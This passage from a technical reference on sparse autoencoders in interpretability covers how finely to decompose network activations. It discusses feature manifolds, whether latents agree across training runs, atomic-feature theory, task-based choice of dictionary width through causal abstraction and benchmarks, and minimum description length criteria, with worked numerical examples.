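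Whether real SAEs behave this way is unresolved. The strongest evidence against it comes from the same experiments. When the points varied in their distance from the centre, as they would if a feature could be more or less intense, the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. They had learned a set of axes, with one latent for each end of each axis. In a Gemma 2 layer, few latents had a nearly identical neighbour, whereas heavy tiling should produce many. Michaud and colleagues estimate α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often Gemma Scope latents fire, but the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative under their formula, so the estimate doesn't help decide which regime applies.

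Checking which latents fire together can distinguish a continuum from a set of alternatives when a few latents act as axes, because most points on the manifold then need several of them. The check fails in a fine tiling, where each latent fires only on its own stretch of the manifold, so the latents look like mutually exclusive categories. Bhalla and colleagues found that groups of latents in real SAEs partly span a manifold and partly tile it. They had more success searching for groups of latents whose firing is strongly related, either positively or negatively.

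Manifolds pose a more basic problem than a dictionary that is too small when deciding how finely to decompose a network. If the features were all atomic directions, there would be a correct number of them. But an SAE can span the two dimensions of a circle with four latents or tile the circle with 24, and nothing about the circle makes either number the true count of its parts.

### Whether two training runs agree

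Uniqueness is the easiest of the three to test directly, by training the same SAE again from different random starting weights and comparing the dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another SAE of the same size. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports much lower overlap, often under 50%.

Some of this gap comes from how researchers count. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) includes a strict measure that treats two latents as the same only if both their encoder weights and their decoder directions match. The design of the SAE matters too, according to the largest of these comparisons. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They used the same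 data in the same order and varied only the starting weights. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About half the latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about a tenth were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%).

SAEs of the original design, which penalize the sum of latent values, were far more consistent than TopK SAEs at a similar L0. About 81% of their latents were stable and 0.3% unstable, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs also used a sparsity penalty, which probably accounts for much of their high figure.

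Gerasimov and colleagues switched off randomly chosen stable and unstable latents, with four unstable ones for every stable one to compensate for how rarely the unstable ones fire. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents were also more likely to mention fragments of words. The term "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable latents.

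Together, the unstable latents occupy a region of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones do, and that region is much the same from run to run, so they aren't just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly every time, but the latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though each run found roughly the same plane. We would expect this from a manifold, because different runs can tile it in different and equally good ways. Bhalla and colleagues offer that as a reason why dictionaries differ. Gerasimov and colleagues add that the toy case shows a sufficient cause but can't establish that every unstable latent in GPT-2 has it.

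In a control experiment, SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few latents that were stable across runs, though automatic descriptions of their latents could still score well. Stability therefore depends on something the network has learned, but a readable latent is poor evidence of such learning.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested three dictionary sizes in nine combinations of model and layer. In seven of them, the share of stable latents was lower at 65,536 latents than at 16,384, whereas one might expect wider dictionaries to agree more if they were approaching a canonical list. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, the share fell from 51% to 32%. However, the number of stable latents can grow even when their share falls. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the share fell only from 44.7% to 43.2% as the dictionary quadrupled, so the number rose from about 7,300 to about 28,300. Training the 16,384-latent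 SAEs for longer didn't remove the instability; with 10 billion tokens, the unstable share levelled off at around 8%.

### Agreeing on directions without agreeing on use

Two runs can have the same dictionary and still describe an input differently. Suppose both have latents for "red square", "blue circle", "red circle" and "blue square", each pointing along the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. When all four properties are present, "red square" plus "blue circle" gives the same activation as "red circle" plus "blue square". One run could use the first pair and the other run the second, with equal error and sparsity.

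*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that dictionaries with this kind of ambiguity exist. It also proves that two runs must nearly agree on both the directions and how they are used if three conditions hold. The reconstruction error must be small, the latents active on any two inputs must point in nearly perpendicular directions, and the latents must occur in varied enough combinations, since no method could separate two that always appear together.

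They then changed the TopK design to meet these conditions. The new version lets latents take negative values, penalises overlapping directions among latents that are likely to be active together, and computes the latents in several steps instead of one. On synthetic data with 4,096 known directions, two runs of the ordinary SAE shared only 11% of the latents that either used on an input, compared with 99.7% for runs with all three changes.

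On Pythia-160M, the full version had the lowest reconstruction error of the four designs, but its runs shared only 38% of their active latents, slightly fewer than the ordinary SAE's 40%. The design that changed the ordinary SAE only by allowing negative values had the highest overlap, at 63%. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to reach the best solution. It may also be that the model's activations are not sparse sums of fixed directions, whereas the synthetic data were built that way. Perfect agreement between runs would be necessary for canonical units but not sufficient, because two runs can share the same bias.

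### A new case for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), the strongest current defence of this view, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that each activation is an exact sum of at most K directions from a total of M. They prove that if the features occur in every combination, with enough variation in strength, no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces the activations exactly. No dictionary can do so with fewer than K active latents, and one with fewer than M latents in total needs at least 2K active latents on some input.

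This seems to conflict with the coloured shapes example, where nine combined latents represented the same shapes as six, with half as many active. The combinations worked there because colour and shape always had the same strength. If an object can be faintly blue and strongly square, a single "blue square" direction no longer fits every blue square, and the advantage disappears.

A second theorem covers real dictionaries, which are too small and only approximately right. It guarantees that a dictionary with fewer than M latents still recovers the most common features if it has the right number of latents active, and that a wider one recovers more of them. The guarantee is weak, because if frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the guaranteed number of recovered features grows only as the square root of the width. Simulated SAEs did much better.

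Peng and colleagues tested the consequences of this view with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match above 0.7 in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, while principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity, never exceeded 15%.

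Peng and colleagues' most surprising prediction is that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a still larger dictionary. This happened for words that start with "a". In the 512-latent SAE, one latent fired on 96% of the cases that began with "ab". In the 2,048-latent SAE, the closest equivalent fired on only 24% of them, because a combined "a" and "ab" latent had taken over. In the 131,072-latent SAE, "ab" had its own latent, which fired on 95% of them. The researchers compare the intermediate latents to molecules, which a larger dictionary separates into atoms.

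On this account, the Einstein latent is a molecule too, and Leask and colleagues stopped too early or kept too few latents active. Their GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every width. Peng and colleagues used 32 active latents in their smaller SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they gave the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip in the "a" latent disappeared, so much of the apparent effect of width may come from too strict a sparsity target. A TopK SAE can also keep a general and a specific latent active together without a penalty, as long as both fit under the limit, whereas a penalty on the sum of activations always favours absorption.

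The theory has passed tests it could have failed, but only on embeddings of whole texts. Peng and colleagues name the activations inside a language model as a natural next step. They also use the latents of their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and a dictionary of a million latents might split those further. The remedy they propose has done poorly so far on GPT-2. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 80 at a fixed width of 16,384, the stable share fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share more than doubled. This doesn't refute the theory, because they didn't also widen the dictionary, as Peng and colleagues recommend.

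## The view that the task should set the grain

A researcher who wants to stop a classifier from relying on gender needs a dictionary that separates gender from everything else the classifier uses, whether or not canonical units exist. Leask and colleagues therefore advise choosing the dictionary size by testing different sizes on the task. On this pragmatic view, no size is right in general, because different tasks need different distinctions.

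### Several levels of description can be right

Keeping whatever works may sound like giving up on finding out how the network really operates. The theory of causal abstraction offers a more principled basis for it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat an explanation as a causal model, which is a set of variables and a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by holding a variable at a chosen value. A high-level model H is an abstraction of a network L if interventions on the two match:

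τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is an intervention on the network, and ω(i) is its counterpart in the high-level model. Run gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's values into high-level ones. The equation must hold for every intervention that has a counterpart.

Their example is a small circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. A variable B₁ is 1 if the first two inputs are equal, and B₂ is 1 if the last two are. The output is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. A neural network with thirteen units, counting inputs and output, performs the same computation in real numbers. One of its hidden units holds the first input minus the second, with negative values set to 0, and another holds the second minus the first, also with negative values set to 0. Both are 0 when the two inputs are equal, so B₁ corresponds to whether these two units hold the same value.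 B₂ corresponds in the same way to another pair of hidden units. The network's second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit.

With inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second pair matches, so the circuit's output is 0. If we hold B₁ at 1, the output changes to 1. If we make the corresponding change in the network by setting the first two hidden units to 0, its output also changes to the value that stands for 1. Because all such interventions give matching outputs, the seven-variable circuit is a correct account of the thirteen-unit network. A coarser account with only the four inputs and the output is also correct, but it leaves out the steps in between.

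Causal abstraction permits decompositions at several grains, but an explanation is wrong at any dictionary width if interventions on the dictionary's latents don't have the effects that the explanation predicts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network has a single idealised explanation of its behaviour on a given range of inputs, rather than several equally faithful ones. On their view, an account is faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The circuit falls short of this standard because nothing in it matches the second hidden layer. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress, and an account that reproduced every activation would compress very little. So a researcher still has to decide how much of the idealised explanation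 to state, even if it is unique.

### A question for each grain

Suppose a language model raises its score for "leash" as the next word by 2 whenever a text mentions a dog, and raises its score for "sled" by 3 when the dog is a husky. There are 100 equally common breeds. A coarse dictionary has one latent for dogs, while a fine dictionary has one for each breed and none for dogs in general.

We might first ask whether the model predicts "leash" because a dog is present. In the coarse dictionary, silencing the dog latent lowers the score by 2 on every text about dogs. In the fine dictionary, silencing any one breed latent lowers the average score over those texts by only 0.02. A researcher who ranks latents by their average effect could dismiss all 100 breed latents, even though together they account for the whole effect.

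Now suppose we want to know why the model sometimes predicts "sled". The fine dictionary makes this easy to answer, since silencing the husky latent lowers the score for "sled" by 3 on texts about huskies, and silencing the other breed latents doesn't change it. The coarse account gives a husky and a poodle the same value, "dog", but the model gives "sled" different scores for them, so no rule that predicts the score from "dog" alone can be right for both. The best such rule predicts the average increase of 0.03.

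In terms of causal abstraction, we may merge the dog breeds into one variable only if they all have the same effect on the output we are studying. The breeds have the same effect on "leash" but different effects on "sled", so the distinctions an explanation can drop depend on which output we study.

### How benchmark scores respond to width

Nobody knows the effects in a real network in advance, so choosing a width by task requires a way to score dictionaries on tasks. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) assembled eight measures for this purpose in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2b and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000.

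One of the measures, sparse probing, starts with a labelled concept such as the sentiment of a text. It selects the latents whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a classifier on those latents alone. If the dictionary has split the concept across several latents, a classifier limited to one does badly, but one that can use five may be able to combine them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin reports average accuracy of 72% with one latent and 85% with five on a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents.

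To test concept removal, researchers deliberately train a biased classifier, for example on data in which profession and gender are correlated. They then silence the latents most closely related to gender and measure how much better the classifier recognises profession. A dictionary scores well if a small set of its latents contains the whole concept and little else. Splitting spreads the concept over more latents, and merging mixes other concepts into the same latents. A related measure, targeted probe perturbation, tests whether silencing the latents for one class leaves classifiers for other classes unaffected.

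The absorption score uses the same first-letter task as the original absorption rate but also counts the partial and shared absorption that the original missed.

Karvonen and colleagues found similar trends at all three widths, but the designs differed more clearly in wide dictionaries. Nested dictionaries scored better on measures of how well an SAE separates concepts, and their advantage grew with width. The effect of adding latents depends on the design, so a width that suits a task in one design may not suit it in another. In an earlier comparison of Gemma Scope dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues found less absorption with 16,000 latents than with 65,000.

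Sparsity complicates these comparisons because many of the scores depend strongly on L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing each method at several values of L0 between 20 and 200. Otherwise, a difference in sparsity could look like an effect of width. They also report that baseline methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks, so a researcher who starts from the task should check whether the task needs a dictionary at all.

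The more serious problem is whether the scores are reliable enough to choose between dictionaries. Chanin scored a single SAE five times with different random seeds, so any variation was noise. From this he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real:

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
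| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Concept removal, 10 latents silenced | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 latents silenced | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted perturbation, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score itself.

Chanin also followed SAEs through training. When he silenced 500 latents, the concept removal and targeted perturbation scores both fell as training went on, as though training made the SAEs worse. On synthetic data with known features, the concept removal score tended to be lower for better SAEs when many latents were silenced. He concludes that researchers shouldn't use either measure to evaluate SAEs. This makes SAEBench much less useful for finding the best width for removing a concept. The larger version of the probing test was the most reliable.

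The audit did not compare widths. Its hardest test used four variants of a nested SAE that differed only in their number of levels, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Dictionaries with 4,000 and 65,000 latents differ far more than these variants do, so a good probing test might well distinguish those two dictionaries. Choosing between two neighbouring widths would be harder. Chanin left the absorption score out of the audit because it diagnoses one failure instead of measuring general quality.

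### Steering a language model

Researchers who use public SAEs have only a few widths to choose from. The Gemma Scope dictionaries that Karvonen and colleagues evaluated have about 16,000, 65,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. Llama Scope, a 2024 collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, includes dictionaries with 32,000 and 128,000 latents. Duan compared these two sizes on a practical problem in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026).

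Steering means adding a latent's decoder direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The same addition may push the output in different directions in different contexts, and may also disturb many other latents. Duan tried to predict both problems before steering, using properties such as how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours and how directly it affects the output words. He measured the effects of steering with 300 latents and fitted a regression to predict them. He then used its predictions to select "clean" and "messy" latents from a held-out set, and steered with them on new text.

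| Result | 32,000 latents | 128,000 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in rank correlation over predicting from firing frequency | 0.451 | 0.420 |
| Gain over predicting from activation size | 0.386 | 0.266 |
| Disturbance of other latents per unit of effect, clean and messy | 0.209 and 0.281 | 0.248 and 0.293 |
| Consistency across contexts, clean and messy | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.260 and 0.222 |

Side effects were predictable at both widths, but somewhat less so in the wider dictionary. Selecting clean latents significantly reduced disturbance in the narrow dictionary (p = 0.0001) but not in the wide one (p = 0.088). When Duan selected latents using only their direct effect on the output words, the clean latents were significantly more consistent in the wide dictionary (0.258 versus 0.210) but not in the narrow one.

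This fits the pragmatic view, since the better dictionary seems to depend on which side effect a researcher wants to avoid. But the evidence is weak. With 25 latents in each group, a result can reach significance by chance, and the difference in disturbance was 0.072 at one width and 0.045 at the other. Duan counted disturbed latents using a second SAE at a later layer, and the width of that SAE changed too. The two disturbance figures are therefore in different units, and some of the gap between them may come from the change in the second SAE.

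### Repairing a tumour detector

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) studied networks that outline brain tumours in MRI scans. They compared expansion factors (the number of latents divided by the number of activations in the layer) of 8, 16 and 32. At 8, the latents were broad and harder to interpret. At 32, they were fragmented, and a much larger share of them never fired. The researchers chose 16 as the best balance. Even at 16, each type of tumour tissue had several latents, which differed in the location, shape, size and depth of the regions they responded to.

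They then used the latents to repair a network trained on scans of adults. On scans of children, the network often marked swelling where there was none. Suppressing the latents for swelling raised the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 39.4% to 74.2% for that class. The score for dead tissue fell by two points, but the average over all classes rose from 67.8% to 76.9%. The researchers tried a wide range of strengths for the edit and could check the results against the correct outlines, so a hospital without those outlines might see a smaller gain.

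This result is useful, but it provides little evidence about which width is best for the repair. Ahmed and colleagues chose a width of 16 based on reconstruction, unused latents and interpretability, and used it in all their later experiments. A dictionary of width 8 might have had a single latent for swelling that worked just as well, while one of width 32 might have separated false swelling from real swelling. To choose the width by task, they would have had to try the repair with all three dictionaries.

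### Whether too fine is the safer error

Researchers who can't be sure of choosing the best width might prefer the less harmful error, which some argue is making the dictionary too fine. A researcher can combine a latent for lowercase "l" with one for capital "L", but can't tell from the value of a merged latent which of its concepts was present. In the dog example, a researcher can answer both questions with the fine dictionary, although one takes more work, but can't explain the model's use of "sled" with the coarse one.

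The argument holds when the fragments cover the whole concept and are easy to recognise. Absorption breaks both conditions. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a "starts with S" latent that fires on 95% of the tokens it should and fails on an arbitrary 5%. A monitor that relied on this latent would miss that 5%. The misses would be concentrated in particular words, so the monitor would appear perfect in a test on texts without those words.

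To fill the gaps, a researcher must find the latents that took over, which can be hard to recognise. A description of Chanin and colleagues' "short" latent, for example, would probably not mention the word's first letter. A researcher with a list of words that start with S could look for tokens on which the general latent doesn't fire and see which latents fire instead. But they could also train an ordinary classifier on that list, without using a dictionary.

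Even after finding every latent that carries a concept, a researcher may not be able to edit that concept without changing others. Silencing the "short" latent removes information about the first letter, along with everything else the latent contributes about the word. Regrouping latents can't separate two concepts that share one, even though it can repair a detector.

If a dictionary is too coarse, steering with a "dog" latent may also push the model towards labradors, because of the hedging that Chanin and colleagues found. But the latent still fires on every dog. A dictionary that is too fine may therefore be worse for monitoring a broad concept, while one that is too coarse is usually worse for finding a narrow concept, such as the reason for "sled".

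### Choosing the story along with the width

One objection is that an analyst who is free to choose the width can also choose the explanation they like best. This risk exists even without a choice of dictionaries. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) recounts a case in which two research teams proposed inconsistent mechanisms for how the same model solved the same algorithmic task, though both explanations appeared valid.

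Causal abstraction provides a partial answer. Accounts at different levels may include different details, but if they make opposite predictions about the same intervention on the network, at least one is wrong. But the analyst must say in advance which interventions count. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that computes its output directly from all four inputs, so changing its counterpart of B₁ does not affect the output. If we allow more complicated interventions, a one-to-one relabelling of the second circuit's variables turns it into the first circuit, where changing B₁ does affect the output.

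Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a further check, which is that an explanation should be hard to vary. They score an explanation E as

log P(data | E) − complexity(E)

and call it hard to vary if no small change would raise the score. If an analyst can replace one story with another without losing accuracy or simplicity, the data give little reason to believe either. They count usefulness on a task as a virtue of an explanation, but only one among several.

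Analysts can also limit their freedom to pick a favourable width by fixing the task, the score and the list of widths before looking at any latents. They can then test the winner on new data, because its original score may be high partly by chance. If four widths are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score will on average be about one standard deviation too high. Training at each width from several random seeds also helps to show whether the winner is stable.

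### Searching without a task

The pragmatic view is harder to apply to open-ended searches. Someone looking for unknown behaviour in a model has no examples of it, so they can't check which dictionary reveals it best.

Researchers could tune the width on many known tasks and hope the result carries over to new ones. Chanin's audit gives little reason to expect this when the candidates are similar. Among the four nested variants, the average rank correlation between measures was only 0.08, so a variant's rank on one measure barely predicted its rank on the others. The correlation was 0.44 among SAEs that differed in design and sparsity, so tuning may help more when choosing between very different widths. But even the probing test with 113 datasets covers only concepts that someone has thought to label.

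A researcher could also search at several widths and use interventions to test anything suspicious. A broad latent might reveal a general tendency, while a narrow one might reveal a rare trigger. This avoids having to choose a single best width, but the four Gemma Scope sizes together contain more than 1.2 million latents for just one place in the network. The researcher also still can't tell whether an even wider dictionary would reveal something new or only split what they have already found. To decide that without a task, they need a criterion based only on the activations and the dictionary.

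## The view that the shortest description should set the grain

Description length is one criterion for choosing how finely to decompose a network. Suppose we want to send a network's activations to someone using as few bits as possible. We could send the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) once and then state, for each token, which latents are active and how strongly. If the dictionary is too coarse, we need many latents to describe each activation, and if it is too fine, we need many bits to identify each latent. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, we compare dictionaries that reconstruct the activations equally well and choose the one that requires the fewest total bits.

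At a 2024 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing an SAE this way and called the result an MDL-SAE.

### Counting the bits

A simple upper bound on the description length (DL) of one token's activations is

DL ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Here D is the number of latents in the dictionary, so a label for one latent takes log₂ D bits, and B is the number of bits for its value. For the GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, each label takes 14.6 bits. With 7 bits for each value, the total is 1,405 bits per token, of which 950 are for labels and 455 for values.

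This bound is loose because it gives rare and common latents labels of the same length and doesn't use the fact that their order is irrelevant. The exact calculation uses entropy, the smallest average number of bits that can convey an outcome with known probabilities. For a latent that is active with probability p, it takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to state whether it is active. If all 25,000 latents were equally common, these entropies would add up to about 652 bits instead of 950. For latents with graded values, Ayonrinde and colleagues round the values into bins and compute the entropy over the bins.

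They code each latent separately and add up the lengths, although a code that exploited relations between latents could be shorter. They do this so that a person can understand each latent without knowing what the others are doing, a property they call independent additivity. This requirement also rules out decoders that combine latents in complicated ways, which might compress the activations further but would be much harder to understand.

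To choose a dictionary, a researcher sets a limit on the error, measured either in the activations or in the model's predictions. They then train SAEs of various widths and sparsities that stay within the limit, round the latents' values as coarsely as the limit allows, and keep the SAE that needs the fewest bits.

Sending the dictionary also takes bits, but it is sent only once, so Ayonrinde and colleagues assume the dataset is large and leave these bits out. This is reasonable for the GPT-2 dictionary, which has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each. At 7 bits per number, the dictionary takes about 134 million bits, which adds 0.13 bits per token over a billion tokens.

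### The cost of the two extremes

Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this dictionary with two extreme ways of describing GPT-2's activations. One is to send all 768 numbers as they are. The other is the lookup table with an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens. Their formula gives these totals:

| Description | Numbers sent per token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 65 | 1,405 |
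| Raw activations | 768 | 5,376 |
| One entry per possible passage | 1 | 2,006 |

The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last row. A reader of the forum version couldn't reproduce that figure, and one of the authors replied that they had multiplied the length of the label by the 7 bits of a value. Naming one of 50,257 tokens takes 15.6 bits, so naming a passage of 128 tokens takes 1,999. The formula adds the 7 bits to this length rather than multiplying by them, and an exact lookup table doesn't need them because each entry already has the right strength.

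After the correction, the SAE still has the shortest description, but the lookup table is only about 1.4 times as long, not ten times. The comparison also breaks the rule of holding error fixed, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the SAE explains 93% of the variance while the other two descriptions are exact. An SAE that explained more would need more bits, so these figures don't show which description is shorter at equal error.

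Leaving the dictionary out of the description length can make a bad explanation look better than a good one. Suppose a smaller lookup table has entries only for the activations that occur in a dataset of a billion tokens. Each label then takes just 30 bits, far fewer than the SAE needs. But the table also needs a 5,376-bit entry for every token, so the full description takes about 5,406 bits per token. We can leave out the dictionary only when its size stays fixed as the data grow. Measuring the error on new text would also show that the table is a poor explanation.

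### Choosing a dictionary for handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the whole procedure on MNIST, a standard dataset of small images of handwritten digits. They trained BatchTopK SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same mean squared error of 0.0150 on test images. About 5 bits per value were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001.

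The narrow dictionaries had many active latents, and their description length grew in proportion to L0, mostly because of the bits needed for the values. Their latents were small fragments of digits, though in the densest dictionaries they looked more like the broad patterns that principal component analysis finds. The widest dictionaries had few active latents but needed long labels, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents were longer strokes that could each be part of several digits.

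This agrees with intuition, since we would also describe a 7 as two strokes rather than as dots or a copy of a particular 7. But the SAEs described images, not a network's activations, so the experiment shows that the criterion can find reusable parts in simple pictures, but not whether it finds the features a network uses.

The formula suggests that the shortest description for a language model may come from a very wide dictionary, because doubling the width adds only one bit to each label. With 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65, doubling the width shortens the description if it reduces L0 by more than about 4%, to 62 or fewer, at the same error. Including the dictionary in the description adds only another 0.13 bits per token when there are a billion tokens. The criterion therefore limits width, but it allows each doubling that removes at least a few percent of the active latents.

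The result also depends on the tolerance. A reader of the forum post asked whether one SAE might be better when few bits are available and another when many are. An author expected this if all values had the same precision, but they hadn't tested it rigorously. If this does happen, choosing a looser or stricter tolerance also means choosing a different grain, and description length alone doesn't determine which tolerance is right.

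### When a split shortens the description

A sparsity penalty sometimes favors splitting features when description length does not. Ayonrinde and colleagues show this with two features, A and B, that are each present or absent. One dictionary has a latent for each feature. The other has three latents that are never active together: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both. The second dictionary always has a lower L0 because it uses one latent when both features are present, while the first uses two.

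Suppose that A and B are each present 10% of the time. Under the paper's coding scheme, the two-latent dictionary costs

H(0.10) + H(0.10) = 0.469 + 0.469 = 0.938 bits

If the features are independent, both are present 1% of the time and each is present alone 9% of the time. The three-latent dictionary then costs

H(0.09) + H(0.09) + H(0.01) = 0.436 + 0.436 + 0.081 = 0.954 bits

when we add the unrounded values. Splitting therefore makes the description slightly longer, even though L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.19.

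Now suppose that the two features occur together 8% of the time, so that each occurs alone only 2% of the time. The two-latent dictionary still costs 0.938 bits, because a separate code can't exploit the correlation. The three-latent one costs

H(0.02) + H(0.02) + H(0.08) = 0.141 + 0.141 + 0.402 = 0.685 bits

and L0 falls from 0.20 to 0.12, so both criteria now favour the split. The break-even point is at about 2.5% co-occurrence. If we count the dictionary, a third direction in GPT-2 costs another 5,376 bits, and the saving pays for it after about 21,000 tokens.

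The advantage comes entirely from coding each latent separately. If we code all the latents together, both dictionaries need exactly the same number of bits (0.938 in the independent case and 0.680 in the correlated one), because both encode which of the same four situations has occurred. Description length therefore gives a researcher a reason to prefer one dictionary only if the researcher requires each latent to make sense alone.

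The example also assumes that features are only on or off. If A and B always had the same strength when they occurred together, the two-latent dictionary would encode that strength twice and the three-latent one only once. At 7 bits per value, this saves 0.07 bits on average in the independent case, more than the 0.016 bits that splitting adds, so splitting would give the shorter description even for independent features. But if the strengths vary separately, one latent can't represent both, and the three-latent dictionary no longer meets the error limit.

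Minimizing description length doesn't prevent absorption either. If 10% of inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, separate latents for "animal" and "bird" take H(0.10) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits. The absorbed pair, "bird" and "animal that isn't a bird", takes only 2 × H(0.05) = 0.573 bits, so description length favors it, as the sparsity penalty does.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a code that avoids this by mentioning birds only when an animal is present. It costs

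H(0.10) + 0.10 × H(0.5) = 0.569 bits

which is slightly less than the absorbed pair, although L0 is higher. They show that a hierarchical code of this kind never takes more bits than the absorbed one. But the encoder and decoder must have the hierarchy built in, so a researcher can't get this benefit just by choosing the right width for an ordinary SAE.

### Putting the cost into the training and the architecture

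Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length only to choose among finished SAEs, and they note that training a whole range of them can be expensive. Other researchers have included a charge for dictionary entries in the training loss. In *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026), the loss is

‖X − DR‖² + λ₁‖R‖₁ + Σ ‖rₖ‖∞

where X holds the data, D the dictionary and R the amount of each entry used in each example. The paper interprets the three terms as the costs of describing the remaining error, the active entries and the dictionary. The last term takes the largest value that each entry ever has and adds these up. An entry used once therefore costs as much as one used a thousand times at the same strength, and only an entry that is never used is free.

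This is closer to the full MDL principle than a sparsity penalty, because it penalizes every additional entry. But the size of an entry's largest value is only a rough substitute for the number of bits needed to state its direction. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) tested a similar penalty on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. The reconstructions were better than those from an ordinary sparsity penalty and used fewer dictionary entries. The paper infers from this that the total description is shorter.

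Description length can also help us choose what kind of part to use. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group latents into blocks that switch on together, so that one block can represent a whole feature manifold, such as the loop for the days of the week. The description then needs one label for each active block instead of one for each active latent. With 25,000 latents and 7 bits per value, naming two active latents and giving their values takes 43.2 bits. If we arrange the latents in 12,500 pairs, naming one pair and giving both values takes 29.6 bits, even with an extra sign bit per value.

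Fel and colleagues also derive the penalty for switching on a block from a statistical model. If a block is active with probability π and its values are spread evenly over a region of volume V, the penalty is proportional to

log((1 − π)/π) + log V

The first term is larger for rare blocks, which would also have longer labels, and the second is larger when there are more possible values to distinguish. Ayonrinde and colleagues' formula includes the same two quantities.

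A researcher still has to choose how many latents to put in a block, and larger blocks always improve reconstruction, so Fel and colleagues compared description lengths on activations from DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. All three of their block designs gave shorter descriptions than SAEs with single directions, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. On synthetic data built from known manifolds, their designs recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. That test favours blocks by construction, so the DINOv3 result is better evidence. It suggests that some of the bits in an ordinary SAE's description are there because the SAE splits up manifolds, and that no choice of width removes them.

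### Grouping pieces of the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues also derive their rule for merging pieces of weight matrices from description length. They call the pieces subcomponents and the merged groups components. A component can span several matrices, and it counts as needed at a token position if the network needs any of its subcomponents there.

Suppose there are k components. If component i is needed at sᵢ positions and contains rᵢ subcomponents, the cost of the grouping is

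Σ sᵢ(log₂ k + α·rᵢ)

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the two terms with two imaginary recipients. The first receives explanations for the whole dataset and gets the full list of components once, so naming a component each time takes only log₂ k bits. The second wants an explanation for a single position and has no list, so we must send the weights themselves, which takes space proportional to rᵢ.

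The setting α determines how much the second recipient matters. A low α produces fewer, larger components, which makes it easier to combine explanations of many inputs into one account. A high α produces smaller components, so there is less to read when explaining any one input.

For example, suppose a grouping has 10,000 components, and two subcomponents are each needed at 1,000 positions, 500 of which they share. If they are kept separate, their description length is 2,000 × (13.3 + α). A merged component is needed at 1,500 positions and contains two subcomponents, so its description length is 1,500 × (13.3 + 2α). Merging gives a shorter description when α is below about 6.6, which agrees with the merging rule given at the start of this reference.

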